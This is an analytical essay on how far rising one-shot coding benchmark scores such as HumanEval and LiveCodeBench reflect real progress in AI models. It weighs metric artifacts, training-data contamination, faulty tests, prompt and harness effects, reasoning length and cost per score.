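"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested four sizes of GPT-3 on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When only exact answers counted, the ability to produce four- or five-digit answers seemed to appear suddenly in the larger models. The improvement was smooth when the same answers were scored by token edit distance, which is roughly the number of tokens someone would have to change to correct the answer. A larger set of test problems also showed that small models that had seemed to score zero got a few answers right.

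Schaeffer and colleagues also examined claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. More than 92% of them came from two metrics, exact string match and a multiple-choice grade that gives full credit or none. For one family of Google models, they could rescore the multiple-choice answers by the probability the model gave to each option, and the jumps disappeared.

Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, defends the concept he helped define, mainly by arguing that people often want exact answers. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and any partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) makes a related point using the example of an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height improves gradually, while the chance of clearing the hurdle shoots up. Many real tasks consist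 of a series of such hurdles, and often nobody knows how to divide a task into steps before a model has solved it. A smooth measure may therefore exist without helping to predict when the whole task will become possible.

Other critics question the smooth metric itself. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) finds that token edit distance is bad at separating easy questions from hard ones and correlates little with exact match. This could happen in arithmetic, for example, because 9,321 is only one digit away from 4,321.

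Some jumps also remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through training on two multiple-choice exams and scored them by accuracy and by two continuous measures. All three measures began to improve only once the training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell below a certain point. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that learned addition from different random starting points. Their results fell into separate clusters, even under a continuous error score.

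So some sudden jumps are probably real. But a steep pass@1 curve isn't enough to identify one, because all-or-nothing tests make ordinary progress look steep. Ordinary progress could explain the fast rise on HumanEval between 2021 and 2024.

There is little direct evidence on code. *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering* (O'Brien, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues, 2024) tested four sizes of the CodeGen model on fixing bugs, translating code and describing code changes, and found no sign of emergence. This is a weak test, because models that almost always fail at every size can't show whether success arrives suddenly. In the paper's worked bug-fixing example, the three smaller models repaired none of 100 programs exactly and the largest repaired one.

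Assuming 100 equally important steps is also too simple for real programs. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that only a small share of tokens decides whether a long answer succeeds, and cites a measurement of 9% in ordinary text. With nine decisive steps instead of 100, a model with 99% reliability per step would succeed 91% of the time instead of 37%. All-or-nothing grading would still bend the curve, but much less.

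### Predicting HumanEval scores from compute

In the same model of independent steps, −ln p is roughly the number of errors to expect per program. The logarithm turns a product into a sum, so −ln p for a program of L steps is L times its value for one step. Halving the error rate per step roughly halves −ln p. For the 100-step program, it falls from 1.0 at 99% reliability per step to 0.5 at 99.5%.

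OpenAI used this scale for the predictions in the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, and registered them before training finished. It set aside the 15 hardest HumanEval problems, sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, and extrapolated a power law in training compute for each group. The report shows the third-easiest group, for which the prediction was very accurate. Predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

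This is good evidence that pass rates can improve predictably, and it partly answers Wei, who had seen no substantial evidence that smooth measures could predict exact-match scores. But it leaves out the hardest problems, where a sudden jump would be most likely. The method needs problems that every model in the comparison solves at least once in a large number of attempts, because the logarithm of a pass rate can't be estimated when no attempts succeed.

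The *GPT-4 Technical Report* also takes the logarithm of each problem's pass rate before averaging, which gives hard problems a lot of weight. For the three example problems from Chen and colleagues, with success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, the average of −ln p is 2.4, while −ln of the average pass rate is 1.0. If the hardest problem went from 0.005 to 0.05, the average pass rate would rise by 1.5 points, but the averaged logarithm would fall by almost a third. The −ln p row in the table above uses overall scores, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's curve.

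In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues tried a simpler version at Apple. They fitted −ln p = A/C^α to the overall score on each of twelve benchmarks, where C is training compute and A and α are constants for each benchmark. They then predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. On HumanEval, the predictions were off by 1.7 percentage points on average. On LBPP, another set of Python problems, the error was similar in points but equal to 13% of the score, because the scores were lower.

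The Apple formula produces an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, when compute is on a logarithmic axis. A logistic function does too, and Chen and colleagues had already observed in 2021 that Codex's pass rate followed a sigmoid in the logarithm of model size. If compute grows by a constant factor each year, −ln p falls exponentially over time under both the Apple and OpenAI formulas, whereas under a logistic law, the odds grow exponentially if model size grows by a constant factor each year.

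A close fit wouldn't show which of these is right. *EdgeBench* (2026) fits growth curves to scores that rise as models learn from an environment. It finds that several S-curves fit almost equally well and chooses between them based on what each assumes about the cause of progress.

The cause of rising one-shot coding scores has changed over time. The predictions for GPT-4 and the Apple results each come from models trained by one consistent method with increasing amounts of compute. The models that have set record scores since 2024 also differ in their data, the later stages of their training and how long they reason before answering. A law fitted only to training compute doesn't account for these differences.

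## How much of the rise comes from problems the models had already seen, or from faulty tests?

Newer models train on larger and more recent collections of data, which may include the test problems, an issue researchers call contamination. A contaminated model can pass a test by recalling a solution, so its score overstates how well it would do on a new problem. Faulty tests also distort scores, because weak tests pass some wrong programs and broken tests fail some correct ones. Contamination and faulty tests can change the shape of a trend in scores as well as the scores themselves.

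### How test problems get into training data

Some problems enter the training data as direct copies. *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?*, by Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, studies problems from Codeforces, which publishes the competitors' solutions and the tests after each contest. Programmers also post solutions on GitHub, sometimes without the problem statement, and a developer who searches the training data for the statement will miss those. Every BIG-Bench file contains a marker so that developers can exclude the benchmark from training, but some of it still got into GPT-4's data.

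Reworded versions of test problems are harder to find. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, which is public. They looked for "semantic duplicates", training examples that pose the same task as a test problem, or a broader one, in different words. For example, one MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contain a function that does the same thing with different code. The search covered all the data from the later stages of training but only 1% of the data from the main stage, yet it found duplicates of every MBPP problem and 76% of the Codeforces problems. Filters that Anthropic, OpenAI and Olmo's developers had described each caught less than 7% of these duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues expect unpublished training sets to contain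 even more, because developers now often use models to rephrase existing training data on a large scale.

But training on semantic duplicates can also improve a model's general coding ability. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on exact copies of half the MBPP problems, its score rose from 46.4% to 63.0% on that half, but only to 48.8% on the other half. Training on reworded versions instead raised the scores to 55.1% and 53.6%, respectively. It also raised the HumanEval score from 55.3% to 67.0%, whereas training on exact copies had lowered it. The reworded problems seem to have taught the model some Python, while the exact copies mostly taught it the answers to particular problems.

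Contamination can inflate the trend because later models have had more time to absorb copies of the test questions. Codex came out together with HumanEval, so it could not have trained on the finished benchmark. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows how the effect grows with the number of copies. It reanalyses Hubble, a set of models whose developers had added test questions to the training data a known number of times. One copy of a question raised accuracy by about 1 point, 16 copies by 21 points, and 256 copies by 40. These weren't coding problems, so the effect on coding benchmarks may be larger or smaller.

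Contamination makes growth look faster only if it increases from one model generation to the next. If a model can solve a share p of the problems by itself and recalls solutions to a share w of the rest, its score is p + w(1 − p). If three successive generations can solve 50%, 70% and 85% by themselves, and w rises from 0 to 20% to 50%, their scores are 50%, 76% and 92.5%. The odds based on what they can solve themselves double 2.5 times, but the odds calculated from their scores double 3.6 times. If w were 20% for all three, the odds calculated from their scores would double only 2.3 times.

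### The training cutoff as a natural experiment

Developers rarely publish their training data, but they often state its cutoff, the date at which it ends. In March 2023, the programmer Horace He reported that GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten very easy Codeforces problems from before 2021 but none of ten recent ones. Roberts and colleagues made this kind of comparison systematically in a paper first titled *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023).

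Training data for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 ended in September 2021, apart from some later additions. The study used Codeforces problems from 2010 to 2023 and puzzles from Project Euler, a mathematics site, from 2001 to 2023. The models wrote programs for the Codeforces problems and gave direct answers to the Project Euler puzzles. Roberts and colleagues estimated how often each problem appeared in the training data by counting mentions of its name or number in public GitHub repositories.

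They then fitted a regression of the form

log-odds of passing a test = a + b · difficulty + c · log(GitHub mentions),

with separate values of a, b and c for problems from before and after the cutoff. The outcome was the share of a problem's tests that the model passed, so unlike in pass@1, partly correct programs got some credit.

For problems from before the cutoff, each additional unit of log GitHub mentions raised the odds of success on Codeforces by 4.5% for GPT-4 and 2.5% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The increases on Project Euler were much larger, at 47.8% and 27.7%. For later problems, mentions made no significant difference at the 5% level. If the logarithm is natural, ten times as many mentions would raise GPT-4's odds on Codeforces by about 11%, enough to lift a pass rate of 50% to just under 53%. On Project Euler, they would multiply the odds by about 2.5. The larger effect on Project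 Euler makes sense, since its short numerical answers are much easier to memorise than the programs Codeforces requires.

The GitHub counts make this better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison. If the newer problems were only harder, scores would fall, but there would be no obvious reason for the link between scores and GitHub mentions to disappear too. Roberts and colleagues also found no significant change in the mix of difficulty levels or topics. The Project Euler result is weaker than it looks because the models solved none of the 73 puzzles from after the cutoff, so no link with GitHub mentions could have shown up.

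### What happened with newer models

Jain and colleagues found a much larger drop in DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model, which solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none from September. Codestral, another coding model, fell from 36.5% on problems up to January 2024 to 28.3% on later ones. But GPT-4 Turbo and the Claude 3 models showed no drastic change over time, and nearly all the models had fairly stable scores on AtCoder problems. *Perish or Flourish?* (2026) found that GPT-4o solved 52.0% of the Java tasks from before its cutoff but only 32.8% of the later ones. Its score in Scala fell by 14 points, to 21.6%. Its scores in OCaml and Haskell, which are rare in training data, were low both before and after the cutoff.

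A drop after the cutoff can also have causes other than contamination. Zhang and Stadie gave five recent models forecasting questions about events that happened after their cutoffs, so none of the models could have seen the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions, probably because a model's knowledge is more out of date for later events. In coding contests, the later problems may be harder.

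To get around this, Zhang and Stadie looked for a sudden change at each model's own cutoff. They compared LiveCodeBench scores on problems from the 160 days before and after that date, using models with 2025 cutoffs as a baseline to cancel out changes in difficulty. After this adjustment, GPT-4o scored 9.0 points higher on the earlier problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 9.5 points higher. Neither model showed a significant jump at any of the other dates tested. This is the best available measurement of contamination on a one-shot coding benchmark, although both models date from 2024.

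The evidence for newer models is less direct. In *AlgoBench*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) altered known contest problems so that the original solutions no longer worked, for example by requiring a program to handle much larger inputs. Five older models averaged 85.1% on the original problems and 53.6% on the altered ones. The newer GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, tested on 52 problems, lost about 33 percentage points on average. But the altered problems need a different or faster algorithm and may be harder, so the drop isn't a measure of memorisation alone. Contamination is also a concern in agentic coding. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores because of it.

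*Beyond Retrieval* (2026) makes a milder alteration, using a language model to change each problem's names, setting and wording while keeping the algorithm and numerical test cases the same. Models that have seen the original may still have an advantage. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) created 2,048 artificial coding tasks that models could solve only by guessing or by knowing a hidden answer, and trained models on the answers to half of them. This training raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points, and by nearly the same amount when Singh paraphrased the tasks. The size of the gains depends on the artificial setup, in which the models saw each answer many times, but the results suggest that a stable score after rewording doesn't rule out contamination.

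### Testing models only on newer problems

LiveCodeBench scores a model only on contest problems published after the model's cutoff, or after its release date if the developer hasn't stated a cutoff. This rules out exact copies of the problems in the training data, but it makes the test smaller. To avoid the contaminated DeepSeek results, Jain and colleagues had to drop all problems from before September 2023, which left 349 of 511.

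The remedy also works only as long as new problems keep coming, and *USA* (2026) describes the latest LiveCodeBench release as ending in April 2025. According to the cutoffs that Zhang and Stadie list, GPT-5 can be tested on about seven months of problems newer than its training data, Gemini 3.1 Pro on three months, and GPT-5.5, whose data run to December 2025, on none. In November 2026, *Guiding LLMs at Inference Time via Bregman Tilting* (2026) was still using the 131 problems from February to April 2025. With 131 problems, a score of 85% has a margin of error of about 6 points either way.

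Models with different cutoffs are also tested on different problems. About 24% of the original 511 problems were hard, compared with 46% of the 175 that version 6 added. A model that solves 98% of easy problems, 85% of medium ones and 60% of hard ones would score 84% on the original set and 77% on the additions, a drop almost as large as the jumps that Zhang and Stadie attribute to contamination. A chart that scores each model on its own window of problems therefore mixes progress with changes in difficulty, unless the scores are first adjusted for difficulty.

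*LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) tries to fix some of these flaws with daily updates. It also leaves out LeetCode, whose problems it describes as easier and especially prone to contamination.

### Wrong programs that pass

HumanEval has only a few tests for most problems, so a program can pass them all and still be wrong. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) describes a problem where the program must return the elements that two lists share, in sorted order. ChatGPT's program sorted them and then converted the result to a set, which doesn't preserve order. It passed HumanEval's tests because the sets were small and happened to come out in the right order.

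Liu and colleagues built EvalPlus, a tool that generates more tests automatically. ChatGPT writes about 30 tricky inputs for each problem. The tool then makes small changes to them, such as adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list, until it has about 1,000 more. It runs each submitted program on these inputs and compares the output with that of a carefully checked reference solution. The resulting benchmark, HumanEval+, has 80 times as many tests as HumanEval, and almost every score was lower on it.

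| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | Odds on HumanEval | Odds on HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen (16 billion parameters) | 32.9% | 26.8% | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% | 2.73 | 1.73 |
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% | 7.62 | 3.20 |

Weak tests inflated the odds of passing more for stronger models. From CodeGen to GPT-4, the odds doubled 4.0 times on HumanEval but only 3.1 times on HumanEval+, so weak tests account for about a fifth of the apparent growth in the odds. The gap between the two models' scores was 55.5 percentage points on HumanEval and 49.4 on HumanEval+, so most of the improvement was real.

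Newer benchmarks have the same problem. Jain and colleagues couldn't get LeetCode's hidden tests for LiveCodeBench, so they had GPT-4 Turbo write programs to generate test inputs. *LiveCodeBench Pro* criticises LiveCodeBench's tests as weak. In one AlgoBench problem, the task is to find the most valuable set of items that fits in a knapsack. Song and colleagues found that every sampled program passed the tests for this problem despite using a shortcut that can give the wrong answer.

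### Correct programs that fail

Liu and colleagues also found defects in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions. Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled special cases and three were too slow. One of the 18, which checks whether a date is valid, rejects 31 December 1999 because of a missing pair of brackets.

A correct program can still pass some of the 11% of HumanEval problems that have defects. For example, no test includes a date that exposes the bracket error. o4-mini scored 99.3% when OpenAI tested it, which suggests that correct programs can pass almost every problem, unless the model had memorised some wrong expected answers. Other benchmarks are worse. *USA* reports that 12 of 70 reference solutions from NaturalCodeBench, a benchmark based on realistic requests, failed their own tests. If no correct program can pass those 12 problems, a perfect model would score 83%.

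Even a small share of broken problems greatly affects the odds when scores are near 100%. Suppose the tests for 2% of a benchmark's problems reject every correct program, and a model's odds of solving the rest double every year.

| Year | Score on sound problems | Odds on sound problems | Overall score | Overall odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9 | 88.2% | 7.5 |
| 1 | 94.7% | 18 | 92.8% | 13.0 |
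| 2 | 97.3% | 36 | 95.4% | 20.5 |
| 3 | 98.6% | 72 | 96.7% | 28.9 |
| 4 | 99.3% | 144 | 97.3% | 36.4 |

The model improves at the same rate throughout, but the overall odds, which can never exceed 49, grow by 74% in the first year and only 26% in the last. Someone who saw only the overall scores would conclude that exponential growth had ended.

If the ceiling c is known, dividing the score p by c − p instead of 1 − p gives the odds on the sound problems. The result depends heavily on c. The doubling time of about 16 months for the latest scores in Vals AI's runs of LiveCodeBench assumes a ceiling of 100%. It falls to about 9 months with a ceiling of 95%, and to less than 5 months with a ceiling of 92%. Interpreting the apparent slowdown on LiveCodeBench therefore requires a count of its broken problems.

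### Progress on fresh problems

In the early years, models also improved on problems they can't have seen. On LiveCodeBench problems from September 2023 onwards, which came out after the training data for both models ended, GPT-4 Turbo was one of the best models that Jain and colleagues tested, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was one of the weaker closed models. The fine-tuned open models, however, showed signs of overfitting to HumanEval. DeepSeek's 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 59.8% on HumanEval+ but only 26.3% on LiveCodeBench's easy problems, while the closed models did about equally well on both. The frontier series on HumanEval consists of closed models, so overfitting of this kind probably affected it less. But HumanEval's problems all came out at once, so researchers can't measure contamination there by comparing older and newer problems.

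I roughly estimate that contamination would explain about a quarter of the steep rise in points on LiveCodeBench from GPT-4o (43.4%) to o3 (83.9%), and 30% of the doublings in the odds, if it added 9.5 points to o3's score and nothing to GPT-4o's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score gained 9.5 points from contamination on problems from just before its training cutoff. Contamination could explain the whole rise only if o3 had recalled solutions to 72% of the problems that GPT-4o failed. For GPT-4o, a 9-point jump corresponds to recalling about 16% of the problems it would otherwise fail.

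This isn't a strict upper limit. Zhang and Stadie point out that a jump at the cutoff doesn't rule out more contamination further back, and o3 may have memorised more than the older models did. But if recall mainly explained the scores, models with later cutoffs should have a clear advantage on this fixed set of problems. GPT-5.5 scored 85.3% and GPT-5 scored 85.9%, even though GPT-5.5's training data extend beyond the last LiveCodeBench problem and GPT-5's end about seven months before it.

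## How much of the rise comes from prompts, harnesses and longer reasoning?

GPT-4 has several scores on HumanEval, all based on a single attempt per problem. OpenAI reported 67.0% in March 2023. By the end of May, a developer who reran the benchmark had measured about 73%, and other users had reached about 85% with different prompts. Liu and colleagues, who wrote the extra tests for HumanEval+, got 88.4% on the original tests. They all used the same 164 problems, so the 21-point spread comes from differences in how they ran the model and some chance.

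### GPT-4's scores and the HumanEval trend

GPT-4 is the middle point in the earlier calculation with Codex, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so a higher GPT-4 score makes improvement look faster in the first period and slower in the second.

| GPT-4's score | GPT-4's odds | Doubling time of the odds, Codex to GPT-4 | Doubling time of the odds, GPT-4 to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67.0% | 2.0 | 8.6 months | 6.4 months |
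| 73% | 2.7 | 7.3 months | 7.9 months |
| 85% | 5.7 | 5 months | 20 months |
| 88.4% | 7.6 | 4.7 months | 51 months |

With 73%, growth is almost perfectly exponential instead of speeding up a little, and with 85% it slows down sharply after March 2023.

None of these rows compares models of the same type, because GPT-4o is a chat model, while Codex and the version of GPT-4 that scored 67.0% are not. That score therefore suits the first period, but the second needs a score from a chat version of GPT-4. *HumanEval on LLMs Revisted in Late 2023* (Li and Murr, 2024) reports 82.7% for the chat version of June 2023. Between that version and GPT-4o, the odds doubled in about 12 months. This slowdown is much milder than the 85% row suggests, but the calculation leaves out the jump from 67.0% to 82.7%, which belongs to neither period.

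The gap between generations is also smaller here. It was 19 points in OpenAI's report but about 10 in Li and Murr's runs, where GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 72.2%. One user had raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from below 50% to 74% just by switching from the chat interface to one that continues text.

A score labelled "pass@1" isn't always a one-shot score either. Li and Murr list pass@1 scores of 91.0% for Reflexion and 94.4% for Language Agent Tree Search, methods that have GPT-4 reflect on its attempts or search through alternatives before the final answer. On a chart of pass@1 scores, these results would put GPT-4 level with GPT-4o or ahead of it.

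### The formatting episode of 2023

In the summer of 2023, many people believed that GPT-4 was getting worse. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, seemed to confirm it. They gave the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the 50 newest "easy" problems on LeetCode and submitted each answer, unedited, to the site's automatic judge. The share of answers that the judge accepted, which they called "directly executable", fell from 52% to 10% for GPT-4 and from 22% to 2% for GPT-3.5.

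The June version had started to put formatting marks around its programs that make a chat window display them as code. The marks cause a syntax error when Python runs the program. The prompt had asked for only the code, so adding them was a failure to follow instructions, but it is weak evidence of how well the model can program.

The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, that nobody had checked whether the code inside the marks was correct. They distinguished a model's capability from its behaviour. A model acquires its capabilities in long and expensive initial training. Developers often repeat cheap later training, which can change how the model responds to a given prompt.

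A later version of the paper, which cites their critique, adds the missing check. With the extra text stripped out, GPT-4 improved from 52% to 70%, and GPT-3.5 from 46% to 48%. GPT-4's odds of success on the same answers therefore either fell almost tenfold in three months or doubled, depending on a few lines of code in the harness. The 18-point improvement is less certain than it looks because it amounts to only nine problems.

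Most harnesses now remove formatting marks, but it is still hard to tell whether a score measures something intrinsic to the model or is an artifact of the prompt. In an October 2023 talk, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) listed this first among the hard problems of testing language models.

### How prompting techniques age

One way to answer that question is to try the same set of prompts on successive models, as Rudyk and colleagues did in August 2026. Their study, cited earlier for comparing GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, also covered two pairs of open models: Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, with 7 billion parameters each, and Mistral 7B and the much larger Mistral Large. All six models date from 2023 and 2024, and none is a reasoning model.

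The simplest prompt contained only the task, which was to write one Python function. The others added two examples of inputs and outputs, a request to think step by step, a mixture of correct and deliberately scrambled explanations, or a request to express the reasoning in code. Each model answered every prompt three times. The harness failed to get usable code for some answers, so 195 of the 218 tasks remained. Averaging the three runs gives these pass@1 scores for the OpenAI models:

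| Prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 41.9% | 42.4% | +0.5 |
| Two examples | 46.2% | 43.6% | −2.6 |
| Step by step | 41.4% | 41.5% | +0.2 |
| Correct and scrambled explanations | 45.3% | 46.3% | +1.0 |
| Reasoning in code | 38.8% | 41.0% | +2.2 |

GPT-4o scores slightly better or slightly worse than its predecessor, depending on the prompt. Adding examples to the prompt raised the predecessor's score by more than 4 points and GPT-4o's by about 1. Rudyk and colleagues suggest that newer GPT models already have built in much of what these prompts used to supply.

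But the mixture of correct and scrambled explanations lowered the number of tasks Qwen2 solved by about 5% and raised the number Qwen2.5 solved by about 6%. A fixed set of prompts can therefore favor the older model in one family and the newer model in another.

The study also contains an accidental test of the harness. It partly replicates an experiment by Khojah and colleagues (2025). On the 195 tasks and three prompt types that both used, GPT-4o scored an average of 6.5 points lower in the replication. That is more than twice the largest difference between the two GPT models in the table. The replication limited answers to 1,024 tokens, which may have contributed to the lower score. Such a limit would severely reduce the scores of 2026 reasoning models.

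### What changed with o1

Before 2024, anyone who wanted a model to reason at length usually had to ask for it in the prompt. OpenAI changed this with o1, which it previewed in September 2024. The company used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train the model to work through a problem before answering without being asked. The model can draft a program in its reasoning, trace an example through it, find a mistake and start again. The user sees at most a summary of this reasoning but pays for every token. Later models often let users adjust how much they reason or turn reasoning off.

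Vals AI used that switch to run several models on LiveCodeBench with reasoning on and off, so that only the reasoning changed. The costs per problem below multiply the tokens per problem by the output price per token, both taken from Vals AI's list. They are slightly too high if the token count includes the prompt.

| Model | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning | Tokens without | Tokens with | Cost without | Cost with |
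|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56.7% | 60.4% | 1,870 | 8,830 | 2.8¢ | 13.2¢ |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 64.6% | 66.5% | 1,240 | 5,330 | 9.3¢ | 40.0¢ |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.0% | 83.7% | 1,530 | 13,470 | 3.8¢ | 33.7¢ |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 69.9% | 80.7% | 1,820 | 8,730 | 0.3¢ | 1.5¢ |
| Grok 4 Fast | 46.1% | 79.0% | 2,430 | 9,410 | 0.12¢ | 0.47¢ |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 42.6% | 80.6% | 1,360 | 8,260 | 0.07¢ | 0.41¢ |

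The gain from reasoning ranges from 2 to 38 points, so no standard correction can remove its effect from a score. Some of the large gains may arise because developers who expect customers to use reasoning have little reason to improve how the model performs without it.

Increasing reasoning effort also tends to help less than enabling reasoning in the first place. The list has two entries for Grok 3 Mini at the same price, presumably for two effort settings. One scored 66.3% using 4,530 tokens, and the other scored 76.2% using 16,340. On HumanEval, where scores were already close to the maximum, high effort raised o3's score by only one point.

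A model that reasons longer can also score lower. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 63.2% with 14,800 tokens per problem, while the related Kimi K2 Instruct scored 70.5% with 2,670. A low score may mean that the model reasoned badly, hit a token limit before it submitted anything, or submitted code in a form that the harness couldn't read.

### The trend without long reasoning

Limiting the comparison to models that used fewer than 2,000 tokens per problem in the Vals AI runs roughly removes the effect of reasoning from the trend. This comparison excludes GPT-5.1 Codex Max because its listed count of 851 tokens probably omits its reasoning. It took 66 seconds per problem, about 15 times as long as GPT-4o, which had a similar token count.

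In October 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best score, 49.6%, both with and without this restriction. Among the models under 2,000 tokens, the best score then rose to 65.5% in March 2025, with a new version of DeepSeek V3, and to 75.0% in November 2025, with Claude Opus 4.5. Among all models, the best score reached 83.9% in April 2025 and 86.6% by November.

Over these 13 months, the odds doubled 1.6 times for the restricted group and 2.7 times for all models. By this measure, about 60% of the growth would have happened without long reasoning. The gap between the two groups opened within the first six months, while o3-mini and o3 were setting records, and then narrowed slightly. So reasoning seems to have caused a burst of progress in early 2025, on top of a slower and steadier rise.

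The 60% probably overestimates what would have happened if nobody had invented reasoning models. Developers can use text written by a reasoning model to train one that answers directly, which passes on some of the benefit. The restricted group also has few models after 2025, because most developers now build reasoning into everything they sell.

### Ability or extra computation?

People disagree about whether an evaluator should remove reasoning at all. One argument for leaving it in is that the model produces the reasoning itself, and doing so well is a skill. Test results support this, because scores don't depend only on how many tokens a model uses. o4-mini scored 82.2% with 3,530 tokens, while o3-mini scored 71.5% with 7,950. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 both scored about 85%, but GPT-5.2 used 19,630 tokens per problem and GPT-5.5 used only 4,640.

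The research group Epoch AI argues in a newsletter article on the cost of running models that more reinforcement learning lets models do tasks they previously couldn't do with any amount of computation when answering, largely by teaching them to make productive use of longer outputs. For example, letting GPT-4o write for 10,000 tokens would not have made it as capable as o3.

On the other side of the argument, a user can raise an unchanged model's score by changing a setting. Comparing GPT-4o with a model that reasons for minutes is then like comparing two exam candidates when one has far more time. The same Epoch AI article supports the philosopher Toby Ord's view that, for tasks a model can already solve by reasoning longer, paying for the longer reasoning often seems more efficient than paying for more reinforcement learning. A developer can therefore gain some points by paying for longer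 reasoning on each answer instead of building a better model, and a chart of pass@1 doesn't show which of the two produced the gain.

A reasoning model's answer still counts as one-shot even if the model drafts several programs in its hidden text and submits the one that looks best. AlphaCode's filtered programs don't count, because AlphaCode ran its candidates on the example tests. A reasoning model has to work out what its code would do without running it, which is part of what people normally mean by being good at programming.

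Reasoning belongs in the score if the aim is to measure what a user will get from a single request, but it needs to be held fixed to measure how fast models have improved at a given amount of work. Money is a more useful common unit for that work than tokens, because a large model does more computation per token than a small one, and DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning was both cheaper and better than Claude Opus 4.5 without it.

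### Progress at equal cost

To compare models at equal cost, an evaluator calculates the cost per problem for every model and setting, picks a budget, and finds the best score within it at each date. With a budget of one cent per LiveCodeBench problem, the best scores on the Vals AI list were 43.4% for GPT-4o in November 2024, 65.5% for DeepSeek V3 in March 2025 and 83.2% for GPT-OSS-120B in August 2025. By September 2026, the best score had risen only to 84.0%.

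GPT-OSS-120B used 18 times as many tokens as GPT-4o, but its tokens were so much cheaper that it cost about 0.9 cents per problem, compared with about 0.8 for GPT-4o. Extra reasoning explains part of the steep rise from GPT-4o to o3, but four months after o3, buyers could get that improvement for about the price of GPT-4o.

The calculation has weaknesses. The list shows only one price per model, although developers sometimes change prices after launch. A price also includes the seller's profit or loss, so it doesn't directly measure computation.

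The same data also show how fast the price of a fixed score has fallen. At the listed prices, o3 scored 83.9% for about 3.6 cents per problem. By September 2026, Ling 3.0 Flash scored 84.0% for about 0.3 cents. The price fell to roughly a twelfth in at most 17 months.

Older data from Epoch AI show a far steeper fall in price for HumanEval. In March 2023, only GPT-4 scored at least 67%, and it cost $37.50 per million tokens. In July 2024, the cheapest model to score that high was a small Llama model at $0.10, a 375-fold drop in 16 months. But the 67% threshold is OpenAI's disputed score for GPT-4, and the same data list GPT-3.5 Turbo at 71% for less than a tenth of GPT-4's price. Neither GPT-3.5 Turbo nor the Llama model would have reached a threshold of 85%.

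### Thirteen times cheaper each year

The most recent broad estimate comes from Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, which Epoch AI published in September. They tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks over the previous three years. That cost fell by about 47% per quarter, or about 13-fold per year. In their main example, a score of 75% on a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology cost 30 cents per question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

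The five benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess, but not coding. The rate at which prices fall varies by subject, from 7–10-fold a year for games to 16–19-fold for mathematics. It also slows over time. The price of reaching a given score falls 75-fold a year when models first reach it, but 4.7-fold a year two years later. The 13-fold figure is therefore an average, not a constant rate. As a possible reason for the slowdown, Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up.

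*The Price of Progress* (2025) includes software engineering and estimates that the price of reaching a fixed score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower decline in the posted prices of 3,208 models. After adjusting for quality, they fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about half. Zhu's index covers the whole market, including many models that aren't the cheapest option for any buyer, which probably explains some of the difference. Zhu also finds that the price of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models increased the number of tokens used faster than the price per token fell.

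These estimates all measure the cost of a fixed level of performance, not ability. The price of solving 67% of HumanEval could keep falling even if no model learned to solve a harder problem. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* describes how a given level of performance gets cheaper, while models also perform better when people spend more on running them. To convert a fall in price into a gain in ability, we need to know how much more a better score costs at a given moment.

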